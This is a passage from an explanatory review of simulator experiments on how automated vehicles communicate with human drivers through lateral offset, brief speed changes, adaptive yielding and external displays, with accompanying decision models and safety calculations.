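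The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. The Leeds vehicle already steered into the middle of the passage in its ordinary approach, and the additional 0.6 m took it towards the space where participants were waiting. Together, the experiments suggest that an AV that is going first should steer towards the middle early enough for the other driver to see the movement, but no further than it needs to pass.

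An AV also has to act as its lateral offset indicates. At the end of the experiment in *Communication via motion*, the AV changed its manoeuvre because of a simulated failure, and nearly every participant crashed. Drivers who trust a signal are in danger if the vehicle then does the opposite, and a clearer signal gives them less reason to hold back. An AV should therefore not move to the edge until it is fairly certain that it will wait.

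These experiments also do not show how the signal works in a queue, because each had only two moving vehicles at the passage. Participants in Leeds said their decisions would also have depended on vehicles behind either car, pedestrians and cyclists, the weather, and the light. Vehicles behind either car did affect the decisions of the drivers in Southampton.

The most basic limit is space. In a lane 3.65 m wide, as in the Leeds simulator, a 1.8 m wide car in the middle has a little over 90 cm on either side, so it could not move a full metre towards the kerb without leaving the lane. Many residential streets are narrower, and where parked cars line the kerb, a car can move to the edge only in the occasional gap.

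A smaller shift might still help, but it would be harder to notice, and drivers could mistake it for ordinary steering. In the calculation above, a shift of 30 cm changes the car's direction by less than half a degree. Braking changes the car's apparent size by even less, but a car wandering slightly in its lane might change direction by nearly as much. Li suggests using an external display where a vehicle has no room to move towards the centre, and the same argument applies to a car already as close to the kerb as it can get.

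## When does a driver turn left in front of an oncoming automated vehicle?

An oncoming AV has priority over a driver waiting to turn left across its path, but its designers may still want it to help the driver decide, since a driver who hesitates and then turns late endangers both vehicles. The AV has little reason to move sideways, so it can signal mainly through its speed. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) tested whether small changes of speed affect what the driver does.

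Nineteen participants drove through a grid of city streets in a simulator with a 55-inch screen, following spoken directions. At each left turn, a truck was stopped in their lane. Once the participant had stopped behind it, the truck drove off and revealed an oncoming AV 80 m away. The participant could turn in front of the AV or wait for it to pass. The researchers told participants that the AV was fully autonomous, and its seats were empty. It had no external display and followed a script regardless of what the participant did.

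The AV started at 17.8 m/s (64 km/h) or 14.5 m/s (52 km/h), which gave a TTA of 4.5 or 5.5 s. After a quarter of a second it did one of five things:

- It held its speed.
- It slowed by 4 m/s over one second and regained that speed over the next.
- It sped up by 4 m/s over one second and lost that speed over the next.
- It slowed by 8 m/s over two seconds and stayed at the lower speed.
- It sped up by 8 m/s over two seconds and stayed at the higher speed.

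Zgonnikov and colleagues call the two brief changes nudges, a term from behavioural economics for small changes that steer people's choices without removing any option. Each participant faced every combination of starting speed and manoeuvre 20 times, for a total of 3,800 decisions across all participants.

The brief slowing made participants more likely to go (b = 0.5, p < 0.001). The coefficient b is the change in the log odds of going, so the odds rose by a factor of about 1.65. The brief speeding-up had no detectable effect (b = −0.13, p = 0.35). The long slowing (b = 1.50) and the long speeding-up (b = −0.78) had larger effects. The table gives these effects as percentages for a participant of average willingness to go, along with the change in the AV's arrival time for each manoeuvre, calculated from the speeds above.

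| What the AV did | Change in its arrival time (4.5 s / 5.5 s gap) | Chance of going, 4.5 s gap | Chance of going, 5.5 s gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long speeding-up | 1.0 s / 1.5 s earlier | 13% | 48% |
| Brief speeding-up | 0.2 s / 0.3 s earlier | 22% | 64% |
| Held its speed | none | 25% | 67% |
| Brief slowing | 0.2 s / 0.3 s later | 35% | 77% |
| Long slowing | 2.7 s / 5.2 s later | 60% | 90% |

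Participants who went pressed the accelerator about 0.6 s on average after the AV appeared. Those who waited signaled their decision by pressing a button on the steering wheel, about a second later than those who went. The brief slowing had no detectable effect on either time. The long slowing delayed decisions to go by 0.26 s, mostly at the larger gap.

Participants could also press a second button whenever they found the AV's behaviour "confusing, weird, or unintuitive". They pressed it overwhelmingly for the long slowing, even though that manoeuvre gave them the most time, and mostly when they had chosen to wait. According to the regression, an average participant who waited at the larger gap pressed it about 3% of the time for the steady AV, 6% for the brief slowing and 46% for the long slowing. The AV never stopped, and participants who had decided to wait watched it approach the junction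 at 24 km/h without knowing what it would do. Drivers at narrow passages had the same trouble with a car that braked but kept coming.

### Why would a delay of a fifth of a second matter?

When the AV slows briefly at the smaller gap, it drives on average 2 m/s slower for two seconds, so it falls 4 m behind where it would have been at a steady speed. It therefore arrives 4 ÷ 17.8 ≈ 0.22 s later, which seems too little to affect anyone's choice.

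The gap looks quite different while the AV is slowing, however. The AV reaches its lowest speed 1.25 s after it appears. At that moment:

TTA of the slowed AV = 59.8 m ÷ 13.8 m/s ≈ 4.3 s

TTA of a steady AV = 57.8 m ÷ 17.8 m/s ≈ 3.2 s

The driver therefore briefly appears to have one second more, but the AV is about to speed up again and will arrive in about 3.5 s.

The slowed AV is only 2 m further away than the steady one, so a driver who judged by distance alone would hardly see a difference. The result suggests that drivers also take speed or time into account. This need not conflict with the recordings in which Peng and colleagues found distance the better predictor of left turns, because in the simulator the AV always appeared at 80 m and participants could tell one gap from another only by its speed. Davis and Swenson, in *Field study of gap acceptance by left-turning drivers*, also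 caution against relying on time alone.

The effect is too small to show that drivers took the momentary 4.3 s at face value. In the same regression, each extra second of starting TTA added 1.82 to the log-odds of going. An effect of 0.5 therefore equals that of about 0.27 s of extra gap, which is close to the delay the brief slowing actually caused. Many participants had also pressed the accelerator well before the AV reached its lowest speed. After 0.6 s, the slowing had lengthened the apparent TTA by only about a third of a second.

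The long slowing is better evidence because, at the smaller gap, it delayed the AV by 2.7 s but affected participants only as much as adding 0.8 s to the starting gap would have. Most of them had presumably decided before much of that delay built up. Drivers seem to go by how the gap looks while they are deciding, without predicting what the AV will do next.

Research on perception supports this. In *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians’ visual time-to-collision estimation*, Wessels and Oberfeld (2024) asked 26 people standing at a virtual kerb to estimate when an approaching car would reach them. When the car was accelerating, people estimated its arrival roughly as if it would keep its current speed. Wessels and Oberfeld also cite research that found the smallest speed change people notice is roughly 15–25%. The brief slowing cut the AV's speed by 22% at the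 smaller gap and 28% at the larger one, so some participants may not have noticed it.

Speeding up changed the TTA less than slowing down did, which helps explain its smaller estimated effect. At its fastest, the AV that briefly sped up had a TTA of 2.6 s, 0.7 s below the steady AV's, whereas an equal drop in speed added 1.1 s. But the experiment doesn't establish that the two effects differ in size. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.14, so briefly speeding up may well have deterred some drivers slightly.

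### How does the drift-diffusion model work?

A driver who glimpses an oncoming car gets only a rough impression of how much time there is to turn. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for simple laboratory choices, people add up such impressions until they have enough to decide. Because the impressions are noisy, the same driver may turn on one occasion and wait on the next, even if the gap is identical.

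In the version that Zgonnikov and colleagues use, a running total x stands for the evidence so far. Positive values favour going and negative values favour waiting. The total changes according to

dx/dt = s(t) + ε(t)

where ε(t) is random noise and s(t), the drift, is what the scene contributes at time t:

s(t) = α × (TTA(t) + β × d(t) − θ)

d is the distance to the AV, and β sets how much a metre counts compared with a second. θ is the critical gap, above which the scene favours going rather than waiting. α sets how strongly the driver responds to the difference between the gap and θ. The driver goes if x reaches an upper boundary, +B, and waits if it reaches −B. The model then adds a short "non-decision time" for seeing the car and moving a foot or a finger.

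The best version has α = 0.55, β = 0.005, θ = 6.8 and B = 1.3. Its total doesn't start at zero but 67% of the way to the upper boundary, at about 0.87. When the AV appears at the larger gap, the drift is

0.55 × (5.5 + 0.005 × 80 − 6.8) ≈ −0.5 per second

Even the larger gap therefore counts as evidence for waiting. The model still produces many turns because the total needs to rise by only 0.43 to reach "go" but has to fall by 2.17 to reach "wait". Noise often carries the total over the upper boundary before the drift can pull it down.

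When the AV slows briefly, the drift at the larger gap is about −0.2 per second at the AV's lowest speed, compared with −1.2 when the AV keeps a steady speed. In the model, then, slowing temporarily removes most of the driver's reason to wait, without adding a reason to turn. This leaves more time for the starting bias and the noise to take effect.

The model grew out of an earlier experiment, reported in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022). Sixteen drivers made 1,878 left turns in front of simulated cars that held their speed. The cars appeared 90, 120 or 150 m away with a TTA of 4, 5 or 6 s. Participants turned more often when the TTA was longer. At the same TTA, they also turned more often when the car was further away, even though that meant it was going faster.

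They also took longer to go when the car was further off in time. A model with fixed boundaries predicts the opposite, since stronger evidence for going should reach the boundary sooner. The researchers solved this by letting the boundaries close in as time runs out:

b(t) = ±b₀ ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (TTA(t) − τ)))

When TTA is well above τ, the boundary stays near b₀ and the driver has time to gather evidence. As TTA falls below τ, the boundary shrinks towards zero and the driver decides on less evidence. The constant k sets how abruptly the boundary shrinks.

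### Which version of the model survived?

For the nudging experiment, the researchers compared eight versions of the model, each with or without a starting bias, a shrinking boundary and a separate term for the AV's acceleration. The table gives each version's score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so a lower score is better.

| Boundary and drift | No starting bias | Starting bias |
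|---|---|---|
| Constant boundary | 5050 | **4610** |
| Constant boundary, acceleration term | 5063 | 4620 |
| Shrinking boundary | 5072 | 4622 |
| Shrinking boundary, acceleration term | 5090 | 4638 |

The starting bias improved the score by about 440 points or more, while the acceleration term and the shrinking boundary made it slightly worse. The acceleration term seems to have been unnecessary because TTA already changes when the AV slows down. Zgonnikov and colleagues note that the simulator's modest picture quality may also have made the acceleration hard to see. The shrinking boundary didn't help because the pattern it was meant to explain had largely disappeared. Decisions to go took longer with a larger starting TTA only when the AV slowed down for a long time. They suggest that the results may differ from those of the earlier experiment because it used greater distances or didn't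 time decisions to wait.

Other researchers have not settled the question of boundaries either. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply models of this kind to traffic. A shrinking boundary improved the fit in some but not in others, even for similar tasks.

The researchers fitted the model only to participants' responses to the steady AV and the two long manoeuvres, then used it to predict their responses to the nudges. It predicted their choices broadly correctly, but it put decisions to wait after a brief slowing 0.3 to 0.4 s too late. It also predicted a second cluster of late decisions that did not occur, because participants often committed to waiting early on.

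The evidence for the starting bias is weaker than its score suggests. Versions of the model without the bias predicted the choices better, but their decisions to go took about 0.3 s too long. The bias therefore improved the score through timing, and the timings are the weakest measurements in the experiment. Participants pressed the accelerator to show that they were going, which drivers do without thinking, but had to press an unfamiliar button to show that they were waiting. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* avoided such a button, partly because it might lengthen delays unrelated to the decision.

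The model has one non-decision time for both responses, so if pressing the button took longer than pressing the accelerator, the difference could show up in the fit as a bias towards going. Participants also forgot to press the button in 11% of decisions to wait. In 30% of decisions to go, they were already pressing the accelerator before they could see the AV, so there was no usable response time. The researchers had to leave all these cases out when fitting the model.

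Participants may well have had some bias before they began deciding, which Zgonnikov and colleagues explain by the instruction to turn left every time. But Bontje and colleagues point out that a better fit with a free starting point does not by itself show that people have such a bias.

### What does the model predict for other manoeuvres?

An engineer can feed any speed profile into the model to predict how often drivers will turn. Zgonnikov and colleagues did this for an AV that appears 90 m away with a TTA of 6 s, slows at 0.5 to 5 m/s² for 0.1 to 2.5 s, and then regains its speed over an equal time. The model predicts that harder and longer slowing makes drivers more likely to turn but also slower to decide, except in the most extreme cases.

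In the model, the chance that the driver goes peaks at 98%, when the AV slows from 15 to 2.5 m/s. The other 2% of simulated drivers decide to wait almost immediately and cannot reconsider, because the model ends each decision at the first boundary it reaches.

Real drivers probably reconsider their decisions. In *Are you sure?* (2024), published as *How Sure is the Driver?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov had 17 drivers make left turns in a simulator and report how confident they were. Drivers who had chosen to wait were less confident when the gap was larger. A model in which people keep gathering evidence after deciding explained the results best. An AV that slows late could therefore still change a driver's mind, which the nudging model can't represent.

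Nobody seems to have tested these predictions since. Bontje and colleagues last searched the literature in October 2026, and the three left-turn experiments they list are the three described here, all co-authored by Zgonnikov. Other recent work addresses different questions. For example, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) examines how drivers respond to AVs that always yield, never yield or adapt to the driver.

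### Would it work outside this simulator?

The 19 participants came from a university campus. Sixteen were men, and all were between 22 and 28, so older drivers might respond differently. The researchers also fitted the model to everybody's decisions at once, and Bontje and colleagues warn that such pooled figures need not describe any single person. For example, when the researchers in the 2022 experiment fitted their model to each driver separately, two of the 16 seemed to decide mostly by distance and hardly by time.

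The departing truck is a bigger difference from ordinary driving. It let the researchers time decisions exactly, since nobody could start judging the gap before the AV came into view. But it also meant participants saw the AV at its original speed for only a quarter of a second. A driver at a real junction may watch an approaching car for much longer, and often has to pick a gap from a stream of traffic, as participants did in another left-turn simulator study, *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*. After watching a car approach at a steady speed for several seconds, a driver might notice a brief slowing more easily, or might already have decided whether to turn.

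Repetition could matter too. Each participant made 240 left turns, including some with very easy or very hard gaps added to keep them attentive. They had many chances to learn that the AV would never stop for them, and a wrong guess could not hurt them.

Brief braking that influences drivers at 80 m may also have no effect on those who decide when the oncoming car is farther away. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) tested similar slowings on 30 drivers deciding whether to overtake a slow vehicle on a simulated country road, with the oncoming car 240 or 280 m away. Even braking at 5 m/s² for two seconds had no detectable effect on whether or when they overtook. At 240 m a car looks a third as wide as at 80 m, and the change may have been too small for the human eye to detect or the simulator's screen to show.

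### Is it safe to invite a driver to turn?

The experiment recorded who went first, how soon participants decided and what they disliked, but these measures don't show how narrowly the two cars missed each other. To estimate the danger, suppose that a turning car has to travel 12 m from a standstill to clear the AV's lane, and accelerates at 2 m/s². It needs about 3.5 s. A driver who judges the smaller gap when the AV is at its lowest speed would estimate 4.3 s, which seems to leave 0.8 s to spare. But the AV arrives in 3.5 s, just as the turning car is leaving the AV's lane, so any hesitation would put the two on course to collide.

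The larger gap would look like about 6 s to the driver but would actually be 4.5 s, which is enough for a prompt turn. Drivers who go within the first second are also safer, because the AV has not yet begun to regain its speed. The drivers at risk are those still undecided when it starts to speed up, and they are the ones a nudge is supposed to help.

Their mistake would be a natural one. For a car that accelerates steadily, Wessels and Oberfeld give the error of somebody who assumes a constant speed as

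overestimate = acceleration × (actual arrival time)² ÷ (2 × present speed)

A car doing 20.8 km/h, accelerating at 2 m/s² and actually 2.5 s away would appear to be about 3.6 s away to someone who ignored its acceleration. Practice doesn't seem to correct this error. In *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration*, Wessels, Hecht and colleagues (2023) told 20 people after each estimate how far off they had been. Their average error fell from 1.08 to 0.57 s, but only because they shortened all their estimates. They still treated an accelerating car like a steady one at the same distance and speed. The participants stood at a virtual kerb, but drivers who often met nudging AVs might have the same difficulty.

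The manoeuvres that the model predicts to be most persuasive would also mislead drivers most. When the AV in the extreme example has slowed to 2.5 m/s, its time to arrival (TTA) at that speed is about 26 s, but it will arrive in just over 5 s if it speeds up as planned.

Zgonnikov and colleagues do not recommend using nudges on the road. They acknowledge that an AV that slows briefly offers the driver the gap and then withdraws the offer, that some participants disliked this, and that the AV's passengers may not want to be jolted for another driver's benefit. An AV could avoid the worst of the danger by watching whether the driver starts to turn and, if so, continuing to slow down, but it would have to be ready to give up its priority every time it nudged a driver.

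## What changes when the automated vehicle always yields, never yields or adapts?

The simulated AVs at narrow passages and left turns followed scripts. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, compared two scripted AVs with one that responded to the driver. Fifty licensed drivers from New York City, with an average age of 27, drove through a four-way intersection in virtual reality, using a headset, a steering wheel and pedals. There were no traffic lights, and both vehicles faced a yield sign. The AV matched its speed to the participant's on the approach so that the two would arrive together. From then on, it did one of three things:

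- The never-yielding AV drove straight through.
- The always-yielding AV slowed down and crept up to the intersection at a low, constant speed. Once it had entered, it drove on.
- The adapting AV used a neural network to judge whether it should go. If the answer was no, it kept slowing down and kept checking until the answer changed.

Yang and colleagues call the third type "contingent" because its behavior depends on what the other driver has just done. They trained its network on earlier simulator encounters between pairs of human drivers. All three AVs looked alike and used the same standard formula from traffic research to control their acceleration.

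Each participant met each type of AV once in each of four layouts. In three of them, the vehicles came from crossing roads: both went straight, both turned left, or the one on the right turned left while the other went straight. New York's rules give priority to the vehicle on the right if both arrive together. The vehicle on the right was always the AV for half the participants and always their own car for the other half. In the fourth layout, the vehicles came from opposite directions and both turned left, so neither had clear priority.

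### How did drivers rate the three vehicles?

After each encounter, participants rated on five-point scales how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had been. They were most relaxed with the adapting AV, scoring 0.55 points higher than with the always-yielding one and 0.90 points higher than with the never-yielding one. They were also least stressed with the adapting AV, by 0.49 and 0.78 points respectively. These effects barely depended on the layout or on who had priority.

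Participants were about 0.4 points more hesitant with the always-yielding AV than with either of the others, which did not differ from each other. The never-yielding AV therefore made the decision easier than the always-yielding one did, even though it was the most stressful to meet. Of the 34 participants who commented on the never-yielding AV, 20 called it aggressive and 15 reckless, but one said its firmness made it easy to know they should yield. Participants hardly commented on the adapting AV, and those who were asked about it mostly said the encounter had been comfortable or fine.

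Yang and colleagues attribute the adapting AV's good ratings to its familiar driving. Participants rated it closest to what they see in real traffic, at 8.3 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the never-yielding AV and 7.3 for the always-yielding one. But familiar driving can also be unpleasant. Nearly all the participants who reacted strongly against the never-yielding AV said they expected such driving in New York, and one of them rated an encounter 10 out of 10 for familiarity but also very stressful. The adapting AV was also the only one that responded to the driver, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of familiarity from that of responsiveness.

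### Who went first?

The ratings leave out who actually went first. The counts appear in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, in which Broaddus and colleagues analysed the driving data from the same experiment in June 2026. Adding up their figures across the layouts gives the following:

| AV type | Human first, AV had priority | Human first, priority unclear | Human first, human had priority | Human first, all encounters |
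|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 3 of 71 (4%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 4 of 74 (5%) | 10 of 195 (5%) |
| Adapts | 34 of 75 (45%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 52 of 75 (69%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |
| Always yields | 54 of 75 (72%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 61 of 75 (81%) | 151 of 199 (76%) |

Participants almost always let the never-yielding AV go first, even when they had priority. They felt more relaxed with the adapting AV than with the always-yielding one, even though they went first less often, so the ratings can't simply reflect a preference for going first.

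Priority made a clear difference only with the adapting AV, where the share of participants who went first rose from 45% without priority to 69% with it. The rise from 72% to 81% with the always-yielding AV could be due to chance. Priority may have had little effect with the scripted AVs because their behavior was fixed. The adapting AV may also have caused part of the difference itself, because it had learned from human drivers and may have yielded more readily to a car on its right.

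Participants seem to have thought little about the rule of yielding to the right. When Yang and colleagues asked how they decide whether to yield, only four of the 50 mentioned it, while 46 mentioned who arrives first and 36 mentioned which way the other vehicle is turning. Most believed that a driver going straight on has priority over one turning left, whichever roads they come from, but that is not the rule for vehicles on crossing roads.

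The counts for the adapting AV fit this mistaken belief rather well. When both vehicles went straight on, participants went first in 7 of 25 encounters if the AV had priority and 19 of 25 if they had it. When both turned left, the figures were 10 and 16. But when the vehicle on the right turned left and the other went straight on, participants went first in 17 of 25 encounters whichever vehicle had priority. In that layout the turning vehicle has priority by law but the other is popularly believed to have it, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

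Geometry may also have helped the vehicle on the right. Where traffic keeps right, the paths of two vehicles going straight cross in the half of the intersection nearer the vehicle on the right. If both enter at the same moment and speed, that vehicle reaches the crossing point first because it has about one lane width less to travel. A driver who doesn't know the rule might therefore still see the vehicle on the right as slightly ahead.

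### Why did a quarter of drivers go second to a vehicle that always yields?

The always-yielding AV went through first in 48 of 199 encounters. Legal priority explains little of this, because participants who had priority still went second in 14 of 75 encounters. Overlooking the AV doesn't explain it either. Participants overlooked it in 26 encounters, but people rarely wait for a vehicle they haven't noticed. If they went first in all 26, then participants went second in about 28% of the encounters where they had noticed the AV, slightly more than the 24% overall.

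The more likely reason is how the AV yielded. It never stopped to wait for the participant, and its slow approach could mean that it was giving way or that it was going through carefully. One participant couldn't tell whether it would "slowly pass the intersection" or wait. Another said, "I just waited there until they eventually went." If the participant also held back, the AV drove through the intersection, so even an AV that "always yields" could end up going first.

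Drivers had the same difficulty with cars that braked but kept rolling towards a narrow passage. It was clearer that a car was yielding when it moved to the edge of the road. An AV at an intersection usually can't move aside, but it could stop well short of the line and stay there.

### What is a response map?

Broaddus and colleagues wanted to describe how drivers accelerate and brake throughout an encounter, as well as who goes first. They borrowed the idea of a response map from game theory, where it means a rule that gives one player's action for each situation the players can be in. Game theorists usually derive the rule by assuming that players choose what is best for them. Broaddus and colleagues instead fitted it to what participants did, using the equation

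u(t) = w_h · x_h(t) + w_a · x_a(t) + b

Here u(t) is the participant's acceleration at time t, on a scale from −1 to 1, with negative values for braking. The list x_h(t) contains the recent positions of the participant's car, and x_a(t) contains those of the AV. The weights w_h and w_a set how much each position counts, and b is a constant. Regression finds the weights that minimize the squared difference between predicted and actual acceleration.

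The equation predicts the participant's acceleration from both vehicles' recent positions, meaning those in a 3 s window that ends 0.5 s before the predicted moment. The 0.5 s gap allows for the driver's reaction time. For example, the prediction for 10 s into an encounter uses positions from 6.5 to 9.5 s. Broaddus and colleagues took both durations from earlier driving research. The equation has about 240 weights, because the window contains 20 positions a second for each vehicle and each position has two coordinates.

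They fitted a separate map for each combination of layout, AV type and who went first that had enough encounters, which was 31 of the 42. Of these maps, 19 followed the expected course. In one example with the adapting AV, the participant began to slow down, braked harder as the AV entered the intersection 1.8 s later, waited while it crossed, and accelerated when it left at about 7 s.

The maps also differed between AV types, at least in the encounters where the AV went first. When both vehicles turned left from crossing roads and the participant had priority, participants braked if the adapting or always-yielding AV came close. With the never-yielding AV, they accelerated, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way soon. When the vehicles came from opposite directions, participants facing the always-yielding AV accelerated early, braked and waited, then accelerated again.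 This pattern comes from only 13 encounters, but it supports the explanation that participants who went second had often seen the AV offer to yield and then begun to doubt the offer.

The fit of the maps is less certain. Broaddus and colleagues tested each map on encounters left out of the fitting and report that the mean squared error was always below 1, out of a possible 4. That is a lenient standard, because on a scale from −1 to 1, a model that always predicted no acceleration could not have an error above 1 either. The two worst maps had errors of about 0.6. Comparing the maps with a model that ignored the AV would show more directly how much participants were reacting to it.

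The maps also can't predict who will go first, because the researchers separated the encounters by outcome before fitting the maps. The drift-diffusion model of left turns does predict this, but not how the driver accelerates afterwards. An AV would need both predictions to plan an encounter in advance.

### Can an AV plan for the driver's response?

An AV can also choose its movements by predicting how the driver will respond to each of them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner on this principle. It scores each possible plan p by how good the result would be for the AV, given the driver's best response h(p), and picks

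best plan = the p that maximises R(p, h(p))

where R is the score, which rewards speed and penalises collisions, for example. To predict h(p), the planner needs to know what drivers want, so the researchers estimated a similar score for human drivers from recorded driving in a simulator. The AV plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

In one study, an AV at a four-way stop received an extra reward if the human driver went first. The AV backed up slightly because its planner calculated that this would make going first a better choice for the human. Nobody had programmed reversing as a signal. Ten participants tested the system, and they went first significantly more often when the AV planned for them to do so than when it did not (p < 0.0001).

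Reversing probably works the same way as moving to the kerb at a narrow passage, by visibly making it harder for the AV to go first. But participants in this test watched the road from above on a flat screen, where they could see even a small backward movement. A driver looking at the front of the AV might miss it, and on a real street there may be a car behind the AV.

The same planner can produce assertive driving. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) also describes an AV that edges into the intersection to find out what the driver will do. Eight participants encountered this AV, sometimes while playing a game on a phone. This is the test that Scarì and colleagues criticise for its coarse analysis. Attentive drivers tended to slow down when the AV edged forward and distracted ones did not, so the AV could tell them apart better than by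 only watching. When the driver seemed distracted, the AV stopped or backed away.

The planner's weakest assumption is that drivers know the AV's plan for the next few moments and choose the best response to it. The left-turn experiment suggests that drivers don't look that far ahead, so such a planner could lead them to enter a gap that is about to close.

### What happens when the AV relies on the rules?

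In *Safe, efficient and socially-compatible decision of automated vehicles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) were mainly concerned with drivers who might not see the AV at all. They had 24 participants, 22 of them men and all aged 21 to 28, drive a simulated truck with realistic blind spots. The truck and an AV started at the same speed on crossing roads, and both went straight through an intersection without traffic lights. The study produced 207 valid encounters with three versions of the AV.

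The first version treated the encounter as a game in which each vehicle either yields or goes, and weighed only safety and speed. The second followed RSS, a set of rules from the company Mobileye, designed so that an AV is never to blame for a crash. The third used the same game as the first but also weighed the truck driver's interests, how well its choice fitted the driver's, and the chance that the driver could see the AV.

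The researchers counted an encounter as dangerous if the second vehicle was so close behind the first that automatic emergency braking took over. This happened in 15 of 71 encounters with the first version, 11 of 68 with RSS and 6 of 68 with the third. One vehicle came to a complete stop for the other in 16 encounters with RSS, 3 with the third version and none with the first.

RSS was therefore the most courteous version but not the safest. All 11 of its dangerous encounters began at over 40 km/h. In one, the AV had priority and kept going, as the rules allowed, but the truck driver could no longer see it and did not slow down. The AV would not have been to blame for the crash. Li, Liu and colleagues also suggest that the RSS version switched back and forth between going and waiting because truck drivers did not pay strict attention to priority.

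The third version avoided one such conflict by braking early enough to stay out of the truck's blind spot. The margin was rather narrow, with the second vehicle less than a second from the conflict area when the first arrived. The third version's advantage over RSS is less certain than its advantage over the first version, because the difference between 6 and 11 dangerous encounters could easily be chance.

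### Should an AV be assertive or deferential?

Supporters of assertive AVs argue that constant caution makes an AV hard to read. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues write that an AV that treats other cars as moving obstacles and plans to stay out of their way is physically safe but "defensive and opaque". According to *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an AV that considers how its actions will affect drivers acts more assertively and efficiently, and in many settings more safely. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) reports that, in recordings of real traffic, left-turning drivers who went ahead of oncoming vehicles often drove competitively, and that this did not necessarily make the encounter less safe. Drivers may also learn to exploit an AV that always yields.

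One argument for yielding is that an assertive AV inconveniences other people. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) describes a planner that takes into account the inconvenience an AV causes a human driver. In simulation, a selfish AV merged closely in front of a human-driven car and made it brake, while a courteous one merged behind it. At an intersection, the courteous AV waited for the oncoming driver to pass before turning left. Another argument is safety, because an AV that always goes first relies on the other driver to see it and give way. The truck experiment shows what can happen when that driver does neither.

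The New York results are evidence against both fixed policies. The AV that always went first left participants in little doubt but stressed them, and it depended on them giving way in 95% of encounters. The adapting AV went first in 42% of encounters and still got the best ratings, so drivers seem to accept an assertive AV if it responds to their behaviour. This evidence is about how participants felt in a simulator, and it doesn't show that the adapting AV was safer or saved time. Yang and colleagues also expect it to do less well where drivers follow different customs.

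The experiment does not isolate the effect of always yielding, because the AV that always yielded also signaled this ambiguously. One participant said it was like meeting Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco, where both cars would stop and wait for each other for up to 30 seconds. A fairer test would include an AV that stops early and stays still until the driver has either gone or clearly declined to go. This AV might cause less hesitation than the creeping one, but it would need a way to end the wait when the driver also insists on yielding.

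## Do external displays help, and when must the signal come?

When an AV stops at an intersection, the other driver has to guess how long it will stay there. A display on the outside of the vehicle could show this immediately and, unlike a move towards the kerb, takes up no room on the road. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested such displays in simulators from 2019 to 2021, with scripted AVs at narrow passages.

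### The Munich experiments

In *Passing through the bottleneck* (Rettenmaier, Pietsch and colleagues, 2019), 46 participants met an AV at a narrow passage. The AV showed who should go first, either on a display at its front or with a laser projection. The study varied the message and when it appeared. Participants got through the passage significantly faster with these signals than when the AV showed nothing.

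Rettenmaier, Albers and Bengler (2020), in *After you?!*, then surveyed 29 people to develop a better design. The new display shows two lines for the edges of the road and a moving arrow for the direction that goes first. The arrow is green when the AV gives way and orange when the AV goes first. In the simulator, 43 participants encountered the AV, one group with the display and the other without. The group with the display took less time to pass and had fewer crashes.

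A display may add little if drivers already understand the AV's movement. Rettenmaier and Bengler's 2021 experiment therefore tested the display and the one-metre lateral offset together, separately and with neither present. The AV either gave way or insisted on going first in each of these four conditions, and each of the 31 participants met all eight versions three times.

When the AV gave way, participants got through fastest if it used its display and moved over. The display alone was next fastest, then moving over alone, and participants were slowest when the AV only braked. A footwell camera recorded when their feet started to move towards the accelerator, giving a decision time that excludes the drive through the passage. Decision times followed the same order. Adding the display shortened them significantly whether or not the AV moved over, but adding the move to the display did not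 shorten them significantly.

The likely reason is that a display appears all at once, while an AV travelling at 30 km/h takes 1.2 s to move aside over a distance of 10 m, and longer if it also brakes. With both signals, participants took less than 0.6 s on average to decide, so many had probably decided before the AV finished moving aside.

The offset seems to have mattered more for safety. The few crashes in regular encounters all happened when an AV that was going first did not use the offset. There were too few crashes to rank the four combinations by safety, but they give engineers no reason to drop the offset once they have fitted a display. Participants also found the AV easiest to understand when it used both.

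The light band in the Leeds simulator had a more limited effect. It made participants much more likely to use the opening when the AV only braked. They also began their last acceleration sooner with the band, after 5.3 s on average compared with 6.2 s without it, but that difference could be chance. The band raised their ratings of safety and trust whether or not the AV stayed in its line, but it improved their understanding only when the AV did. Li concludes that a display adds almost nothing to understanding once the movement is clear, which contradicts the Munich ratings.

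However, the Munich arrow showed who should go first whether or not the AV was yielding, whereas the Leeds band signalled only that it was yielding. Nearly all the Leeds participants also used the opening when the AV moved over, which left little for the band to improve. One participant compared the light to "knowing someone is waving at you". Another said they might mess with the AV to confuse its systems unless it made its intention clear.

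### How early must the signal come?

Rettenmaier and Bengler based the timing of the AV's signal on what a driver has to do after it appears. Their model allows 0.100 s for detecting the signal, 0.035 s for looking at it and 0.600 s for moving a foot to the pedal. The remaining 0.603 s of the 1.338 s total is for the decision.

The driver then needs room to brake comfortably, at 2 m/s², and to stop before the passage. The AV signals when the driver is 1.338 s away from the point where this braking would have to start. For a driver travelling at speed v, the distance from the passage at that moment is

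signal distance = v × 1.338 s + v² ÷ (2 × 2 m/s²) + stopping margin

At 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), the driver covers about 11 m while reacting and 17.4 m while braking. With a margin of 5 m, which is the distance the AV itself kept when it stopped, the signal has to come 33.5 m before the passage. (The model measures to the middle of the passage, so it also adds half the passage's length.) The same calculation for other speeds gives:

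| Driver's speed | Travelled while reacting | Travelled while braking | Distance from the passage when the AV signals |
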